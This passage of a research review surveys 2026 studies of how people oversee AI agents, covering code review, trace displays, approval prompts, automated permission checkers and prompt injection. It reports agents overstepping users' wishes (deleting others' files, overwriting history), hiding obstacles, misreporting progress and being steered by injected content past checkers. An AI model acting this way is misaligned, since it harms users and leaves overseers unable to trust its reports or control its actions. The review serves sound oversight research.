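In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the user's wishes change during a task. Their benchmark, RealCLI, runs each of 101 command-line tasks in two ways. In one, the agent receives complete instructions and works alone. In the other, a scripted user reveals the instructions in pieces, corrects the agent, revises requirements and decides whether to authorise risky actions. Across 11 models running in Claude Code, the average success rate was 46.8% with the user and 47.4% without.

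RealCLI compares interaction with full information, since the agent working alone had everything in writing from the start, whereas the gains in Ambig-SWE come from comparing interaction with missing information. The similar success rates in RealCLI therefore don't show that talking to a user is useless. They mean that agents coped about as well with piecemeal instructions as with complete ones. The user probably made this easier by volunteering some details whether or not the agent asked.

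The averages also hide many differences between individual results. In 17.9% of runs the agent succeeded only with a user, and in 18.5% it succeeded only without one. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between attempts, but Liu and colleagues also found patterns. Users helped most when they added a local requirement that the agent could check, as in data analysis. Agents did worse when a new request had to fit with earlier ones, because they often treated it as replacing the whole goal.

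In 91.0% of successful runs with a user, the agent failed at least one applicable collaboration check, for instance by not getting authorisation or not communicating a risk. This figure may overstate how badly the agents collaborated, because Liu and colleagues assigned six scenarios to each task and required an agent to satisfy every applicable item in a scenario. An agent with an independent two-thirds chance of passing each of the six scenarios would fail at least one in 91% of runs.

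Results varied widely between checks. Agents passed 98.8% of scenarios in which the user changed a requirement several times, 54.4% of those that required them to keep an earlier constraint in force, and 29.3% of those in which instructions from different points in the conversation conflicted. When agents failed to keep a constraint, the finished product broke it in 91.3% of cases. Among the broken products for which communication checks also applied, 53.3% came from agents that had passed all those checks. For example, an agent could respond properly to "don't change the file format" and then deliver the wrong format, and a supervisor who read only the conversation would think the misunderstanding had been resolved.

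The software that runs a model can also affect whether it leaves the user in control of risky or unauthorised actions. Liu and colleagues scored each combination of model and agent program on this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60 out of 100 in Claude Code and 0 in another program, Terminus-2. A type of scenario counted only if the model passed it at least 75% of the time, so a model that scored 0 may still have behaved safely in some runs. But a developer who chooses a model by its safety record in one program could get quite different behaviour in another.

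### What simulated users cannot show

The simulated users in these benchmarks are given the right answer in writing. Real users may not know what they want until they see a first version, or may not understand the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about code details that an ordinary user would not know. They also acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

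To make simulated users less ideal, Chen and colleagues drew on records of developers talking to coding agents and created an expert who answers precisely, a vague user who leaves out details, and a user who keeps changing their mind. The average document score across the six models was 0.61 with the expert, 0.43 with the vague user and 0.44 with the user who kept changing their mind. With vague users, 18% of questions uncovered a requirement, compared with 45% for experts. Benchmarks whose users always answer precisely are therefore likely to overstate the value of asking questions.

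Simulated users also answer a twentieth question as readily as the first, so these tests can't show whether people would tire, answer carelessly or turn the questions off. HiL-Bench counts irrelevant questions in a separate score, but its pass rates don't account for the time a person would spend answering.

Most importantly for supervision, a person has to look at the work, spot the error and decide that it is worth mentioning, while RealCLI's simulated user delivers scripted corrections when set conditions arise. Simulations can therefore show how an agent responds to a correction, but not how often a person would make one.

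### Studies with real people

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) reported an early study of people working with agents on travel plans, data analysis and literature reviews. Among the collaborations that produced a result, real users' evaluations favoured joint work over an agent's solo work 86% of the time for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. Yet 65% of the cases with real users showed communication errors. The win rates also do not show whether the users would have done better by themselves.

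A puzzle experiment shows in more detail how misunderstandings persist. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1. A "helper" could see a target pattern of four pieces and had to tell a "worker" which of 24 similar pieces to use and where to place them. The model was the helper for half the participants and the worker for the rest. Half the pairs had a shared view that let the helper see the worker's progress. Each pair solved a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in new arrangements.

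Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles. Neither group improved significantly from one puzzle to the next, although human pairs in earlier research became more efficient as they settled on names for the pieces. Human pairs also tend to talk more when they cannot see the same thing, but in this study pairs without a shared view less often asked for clarification or corrected each other. In one exchange, a participant asked whether a piece was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress, then moved on to the next instruction. In another, a participant told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

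The study had ten people in each combination of role and view and used a model from 2025, so the details may not hold for current agents. But a shared view helped, and conversation alone did not make up for the lack of one, which suggests that a supervisor should be able to see the state of the work.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Participants were familiar with chatbots but had never used an agent. The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and most participants completed them reasonably well. Average usability ratings ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and task.

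Shome and colleagues found five kinds of difficulty behind those ratings. Users did not know what the agents could do, and the agents acted as if they had already earned users' trust, failed to adapt to different ways of working, produced too much text and judged their own progress poorly. Several of these were communication gaps. One participant said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it." An agent planning a trip did not ask another participant whether they wanted one bed or two. A third requested slides about bats and got a stream of photographs with little text, as if the participant were already an expert.

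People's habits contribute to the gap. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, some of it as unhelpful as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including the difficulty of checking an answer and of putting a criticism into words. They then built an interface with aids for each barrier, and the 20 people who tested it gave more frequent and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. The study concerns chatbots, but people who supervise agents face the same barriers and have more work to check.

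### Problems that agents don't report

Users can correct only the problems they know about, and agents do not always report problems. Trinh and colleagues classified agents' failures in HiL-Bench. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's task-alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A user could have caught this by reading the reasoning, but would have had to find the mistake independently if they looked only at the answer.

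RealCLI scores how accurately agents disclose risks, limits and task status. None of the 33 combinations of model and agent program scored above 50 out of 100, although the 75% threshold again makes the scale strict. Agents generally did better at making their plans and progress understandable, so a clear running commentary is weak evidence that an agent has disclosed what went wrong.

Fourteen of the 31 participants in the study by Shome and colleagues ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator generally froze in these cases without explanation. Some participants blamed their own security settings or lack of skill, and one had not realised that the agent was failing. More text would not necessarily have helped, since many participants who used Manus found it hard to pick out the important events in its long activity logs.

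*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. However, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Developers can change instructions without retraining the model, but users of the same model in other software may not benefit.

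On long projects, even an accurate report can mislead once circumstances change. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that a stored plan can stay the same while its meaning for the work changes. An agent might, for example, follow a written specification after the team has dropped the assumption behind it. They recommend rebuilding shared understanding at consequential moments. They drew this idea from two studies of teams and their own experience, and have not yet tested it. Giving agents more written background may not be enough. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background information raised running costs and did not generally improve success.

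## Experiments in which people check an agent's work for mistakes

When an agent doesn't report a problem, its user has to find it. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people find such problems. Researchers gave participants work from an AI system and asked them to judge or correct it. The researchers knew which work was wrong, so they could calculate detection rates.

### Faults that pass the tests

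In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions with a coding agent. One function added up members' charges, and another merged overlapping class times. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and the code had to pass a set of tests before they could move on. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

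The researchers controlled what the agent first wrote. For each participant, two functions were correct, two had a fault that made the tests fail, and two had a silent fault, meaning the code was wrong but passed the tests. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, as expected, since a comment pointed out the problem and they could not continue until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. Without a person, all 71 would have remained, so checking helped but left most of them in place.

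The researchers used recordings of what participants typed, ran and asked to trace how far each check got:

| Stage reached | All cases (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 11 | 19 |
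| Fixed the fault by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed the fault by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants did more than the study required in all but six cases, but their extra checks were often too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to "check" its code. In 29 of the 43 missed cases, they never checked a risk specific to the task. When they had evidence that revealed the fault, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. They failed to repair four of the faults they recognised. They fixed two other faults without going through these stages, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

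The billing task shows why general checks fail. The function had to combine approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays $50 and then gets a $50 refund, the total should be zero, but the faulty code gives $50. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. A test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either, because the faulty code correctly leaves cancelled charges out. The participant has to consider that the code might mishandle refunds, then test one or read that part of the code.

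Participants who asked the agent to test its own work often left this judgement to the agent too. Such tests can still be useful if the person understands what they cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the task required the function to treat them alike. They tested that requirement themselves, and the code failed.

Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, with 9 of 12 participants fixing the fault. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, in which the agent merged back-to-back classes because it treated a class ending at 10:00 as overlapping one starting at 10:00. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

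### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rarely knew when they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.3 when they fixed the fault and 4.1 when they didn't. A team that rechecked only the work its reviewers felt unsure about would overlook most of these faults.

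Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same problem with much smaller pieces of code. An assertion is a line that states a condition the program must meet, such as "the list is sorted", and raises an error if the condition fails. Some researchers hope that people can supervise AI-written code by checking short assertions instead of whole programs. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions that a language model had written for a set of functions. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident whether their judgement was right or wrong.

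These programmers detected wrong assertions 49% of the time and rejected right ones 26% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. These rates give a sensitivity $d'$ of about 0.6, which is poor, and a criterion of about 0.3, a mild leaning towards acceptance. The leaning varied a lot between functions. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it allowed for repeats, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of participants spotted this error, while 92% accepted the right assertion. For another function, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the right one.

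In two studies, people spent longer on the faults they caught than on those they missed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent faults they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the difference must be time spent on repairs. Kaufman and Murali asked people only for a judgement, and the gap was smaller: people took 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. People who already suspect a fault may also take longer to confirm it, so neither study shows that making people spend more time would help them find more faults.

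A follow-up by Kaufman and Murali, in which ten other programmers thought aloud, supports this possibility. Participants who judged an assertion wrong often worked through an example that would break it, but in 14 of those 18 cases they were confirming a doubt they already had. That fits the billing task, where a test that reveals the mistake is easy to write once refunds look suspicious, but becoming suspicious is harder.

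In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their percentages represent about 2 of 12 faults and 8 of 14. Kaufman and Murali, by contrast, found no evidence that experience or Python skill predicted accuracy. The results may differ because testing and repairing a function draws more on ordinary programming skill than judging a dense logical condition does. Experience with AI tools made no detectable difference in either study.

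The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught it. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may make people feel they were thorough. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, because those who generally rated themselves highly did not check more. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show who was checking well.

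### Whether people stay alert

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three functions before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of silent faults in the first set and 51% in the second. They did extra checking about as often as before, but it more often led them to recognise and fix faults. The improvements in recognising and fixing faults remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, but the increase in relevant checks did not.

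The results may have taught participants what to look for, but by then they had also had more practice and more reason to expect trouble. One said that failing a function they thought was right suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". This suspicion was reasonable, since two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty. However, average confidence on silent faults barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

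The study also offers weak evidence that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second result came from only six people.

Another reason for caution is that participants fixed about 40% of silent faults whether these came before or after the round's visible failure. If alertness simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 40%, not fallen to 9%. One success may have made the six people more complacent than they were at the start, or they may have been unlucky or unusually weak at these tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. To settle the question, a larger study would have to deliberately vary the gap between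 failures.

### Long traces and clearer displays

Reading an agent's trace should help people find faults that are not visible in the final answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it did three jobs at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and agent together got the job wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the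 trace long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else.

The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. Someone who checks an agent's work against the agent's own account will miss any mistake that is also in the account.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and ticked each one it met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum membership did not want guest passes. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each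 display.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display did best, but each display came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants also spent more time with the specification display. They opened the original trace eight times with it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display, because they had trouble connecting the list of requirements to what the agent had done.

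The researchers then built a final design that linked requirements and assumptions directly to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new design, at 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77%) compared with 35 out of 48 (73%).

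The paper's confidence averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. The two extra correct judgements therefore came from fewer false alarms, and the new design did not increase the number of errors found.

The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. When they accepted a right answer, it was 5.0 and 4.7, respectively. With the old display, lower confidence therefore gave some warning that an accepted answer might be wrong, but with the new one it did not.

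The study had 12 participants, so all of these estimates are uncertain. The effect on accuracy could plausibly be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and there may have been no time saved on wrong answers. The evidence for an increase in misplaced confidence is somewhat stronger, but the plausible range for that effect also comes close to zero. The column of green ticks may have caused this increase. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick beside it.

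### Why a reasonable-looking process persuades

Participants in the second study who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow a good plan and carry out one step badly. A sensible way to answer the aquarium question is to find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the annual pass. A summary of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

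A sensible process is therefore weak evidence of a right answer. Suppose a summary looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, a reasonable summary raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 53%. A reviewer would learn more by checking whether the youth price appears on the aquarium's website.

Hiding the process would not solve the problem, because seeing it does help people find some errors. One participant rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. Reviewing the process works well for noticing skipped steps, but less well for noticing steps the agent got wrong.

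Studies of AI systems other than agents suggest that people often treat an explanation as a reason to agree. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that an AI system lacked crucial information about personality fit. They agreed with it in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Showing reasoning raised agreement by only about four percentage points, but its mere presence should not have raised agreement, and longer reasoning added almost nothing.

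Agreement may also reduce scrutiny. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors, and those who agreed with the model's conclusion detected fewer of them. This is a correlation, and people who miss an error have more reason to agree with the conclusion. Still, it suggests that supervisors may look least closely at answers they already expected. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning trace judged 64.5% of its answers correct, but 41.9% of those were wrong.

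Kaufman and Murali varied the quality of explanations by adding comments that described the assertions. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve judgements over no comment. Comments that left out part of the condition led to significantly lower accuracy than exact ones, yet participants who saw them were more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A partial explanation can apparently make people feel they understand code without helping them judge it.

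### The load of checking

Checking also takes effort, which can offset some of the benefit of using an agent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, call this verification load. They had 60 people do three Python tasks and compared working without AI to using the same model through suggestions inside the code, a chat window or a structured request form. AI help reduced reported workload, sped up the work and improved correctness. The researchers estimated how much checking and repair each person had to do by combining signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching between windows into an index. This index partly accounted for increases in stress and fatigue over the session.

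The index is an indirect measure. Failed runs and rewriting also happen when a task is going badly for other reasons, which could itself be stressful. The experiment supports the claim that how people use a model affects how much work they have left, but it is weaker evidence that checking in particular tires them.

People may not notice the extra effort of working with an AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short pieces of Java code with and without Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking more attention. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI help, but the students did not report a higher workload. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower in a quiz they took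 afterwards without the chatbot.

The students understood the code about equally well in both conditions, but most scores were so high that the test left little room for improvement. Some of the added load came from deciding what to ask the chatbot and reading its replies, not from checking. The participants were also students reading at most about 70 lines of code, not professionals supervising an agent. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on reviewers to report when checking has become too demanding.

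### What short tasks leave out

Faults were far more common in these experiments than they usually are at work. Two thirds of the agent's functions in *Looks Fine to Me* started out faulty, and half the answers in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were wrong. Research on rare targets predicts that people would miss a larger share of these faults if they appeared in only one task in a hundred. Participants also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

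Other features of the experiments could have made detection worse. Participants were checking unfamiliar work that they had no personal reason to care about, and one programmer said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. A developer who knows a billing system well might think of refunds immediately. People who set their own tasks also know what they want, although that can change as they see results. Some errors are obvious only to the person who made the request. Detection rates in daily work could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies.

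The type of fault matters too. Dissanayake and colleagues designed silent faults to pass their tests, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used mistakes an agent had actually made. Faults from current agents in large software projects may be easier or harder to spot than either kind, and a project's own tests may catch more of them before anyone checks the work.

A single session also cannot show how people adapt to an agent over months. They might learn where it tends to fail, or stop checking because it seldom fails. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), engineers surveyed six months apart described a shift from doing the work to supervising code that AI had written. Their accounts show that the job is changing, but not whether they have become better or worse at finding mistakes.

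## Experiments in which people must stop a dangerous action

Someone who answers an approval prompt usually takes seconds and may be unable to undo a wrong answer, whereas participants who checked an agent's finished work could run tests, reread a page or spend ten minutes investigating a doubt. Researchers measure how well people answer these prompts by planting dangerous actions and counting how many people refuse them. The threat in these experiments is always the agent's own action, whether it results from a misunderstanding, a manipulative website or prompt injection.

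### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

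Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated checker used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
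| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the checker would raise the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have to answer every prompt in about 175 sessions to stop one more dangerous command.

The testers were especially poor at catching dangerous commands that the checker missed. They refused 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people and the checker had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

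Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Either fatigue or the rare-target effect could explain the decline. Differences between testers could also contribute, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who approve without reading may get through more prompts, which would make them more common among those tested late. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the timing of the command at random.

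### How far the result reaches

Anthropic tested its own product and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, which may have been a kind the checker handles well. The checker may therefore not catch 89% of dangerous commands elsewhere, but a modest bias wouldn't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Some outside evidence also suggests that the checker works. When the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, the checker missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, although Anthropic had seen some of those attacks between the two tests.

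The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so 13.6% may well understate how often developers would protect their own live database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The tiny gain from adding people to the checker applies only to reviewers like these. If more attentive reviewers caught 60% of the commands the checker missed, the combined detection rate would be about 96%.

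Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity, $d'$. It would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the overall refusal rate among real users, and zero if they refused 13.6%, because they would then have refused harmless prompts as often as dangerous ones. The missing rate doesn't change how many dangerous commands they let through, but without it nobody can tell whether they were poor at recognising danger or just reluctant to refuse anything.

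Finally, the experiment tested only one kind of event, a clearly dangerous command. That makes the testers' low detection rate more worrying, because subtler dangers should be harder to spot. The experiment may also overstate how well the checker works, because actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them are harder to detect.

### When the danger depends on what the user meant

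Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the risk but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

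People have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the checker is "arguably a regression". It still recommended in August that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers in three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents carried out jobs such as deleting old files, and the researchers compared each proposed action with a list of what the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files as well,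 and the checker approved the deletion.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. This was unsurprising, since 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool output. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, it approved fewer forbidden actions only because it refused to give a verdict on many requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

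Stating the rule in the request helped much more. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying, for instance, that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular user. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's checker then approved 8% of forbidden actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of permitted ones, down from 42%. (The 67% differs from the 54% in the table because the checker's decisions can vary between runs.) When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

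Closing a communication gap in advance accounted for most of the threat detection in these tasks, so one sentence from a user might achieve more than dozens of approval prompts. However, the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, while a real user has to realise which restriction matters. The study also had no human reviewers, so it did not test whether the users who wrote the vague requests would have caught the forbidden actions.

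### Reviewers who know the goal

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave that chance to 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands, and knew the goals for the day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for those goals. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

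The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, so participants could tell the two apart reasonably well. They had no more at stake than Anthropic's testers, which suggests that artificial conditions alone do not explain the 13.6%. But overreach made up more than a third of the actions, each prompt described the action in plain language, and the study took only about 11 minutes.

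Participants blocked some actions far more often than others. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some of these approvals may not have been oversights, because a participant could reasonably have welcomed the call even though it was outside the assigned task.

For another 44 participants, a model first screened the actions. It allowed eight necessary actions and escalated the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach. Blocking everything the model escalated would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

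A third group of 35 people set rules in advance to allow, ask about or never permit actions in four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. After adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve or reject each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach they were asked about. Some participants had said before the task that the assistant should never do certain things. When their rules later led the assistant to ask about those same actions, they allowed them in 24 of 56 cases. Yan cannot say why this group was more permissive, but stating a preference beforehand clearly did little to stop people from approving a specific request that went against it.

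### What the prompt leaves out

An action can also look harmless because the approval prompt omits what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to fill the report with raw invoice data and then ask permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

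The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four types of prompt, 20 to each. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones. The refusal rates and times in the table come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the standard signal detection formulas.

| Prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
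|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Better information helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but also made them more willing to refuse both. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect works better than showing a full log, since the plausible range for the difference includes zero. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

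Even with the barest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers detected harmful requests at more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. These volunteers expected to judge requests and had no other task, and half the requests were harmful. The higher rate fits the theories about divided attention and rare targets, but the people and the requests also differed, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered most. The researchers warn that habit may become the main danger when harmful requests are rare.

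The stated effects were always correct in the experiment. In practice, software would have to determine them, and the researchers' program missed or could not assess 13 of 120 harmful actions in a separate test. A reviewer who trusts a confident but wrong summary could do worse than one who reads the log.

### Manipulative websites

A website can also steer an agent into an unwanted action. "Dark patterns" are interface designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. When overseeing, they watched recordings of Operator at work and could approve by letting the recording continue or object by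 skipping the task.

People who oversaw Operator avoided 10 of the 16 manipulative designs more often than people working alone did, and 2 less often. Everyone in both groups avoided the other four. (The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14, but its table does not support that.) Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% with Operator. The gains were largest for pre-ticked boxes (33% to 80%) and confusingly worded questions (45% to 82%). Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% for sites that falsely implied registration was compulsory.

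People supervising Operator did better than people working alone, but this does not show that they improved on the agent's own performance. In an earlier phase without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervision could therefore help mainly in those five cases. There, people working with Operator avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, so they often failed to protect themselves even when the agent paused to ask.

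People often avoided manipulation by ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This counted as a success even if they hadn't noticed the manipulation. Since every site contained a dark pattern, the experiment couldn't measure how often people would stop harmless tasks, and someone who stopped every task would have scored well.

Overseeing the agent may even have made people less observant. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did themselves. Several admitted looking only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." With 22 participants, the difference could be due to chance, but it would fit with people watching the agent instead of the page.

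### Noticing that an outsider has influenced the agent

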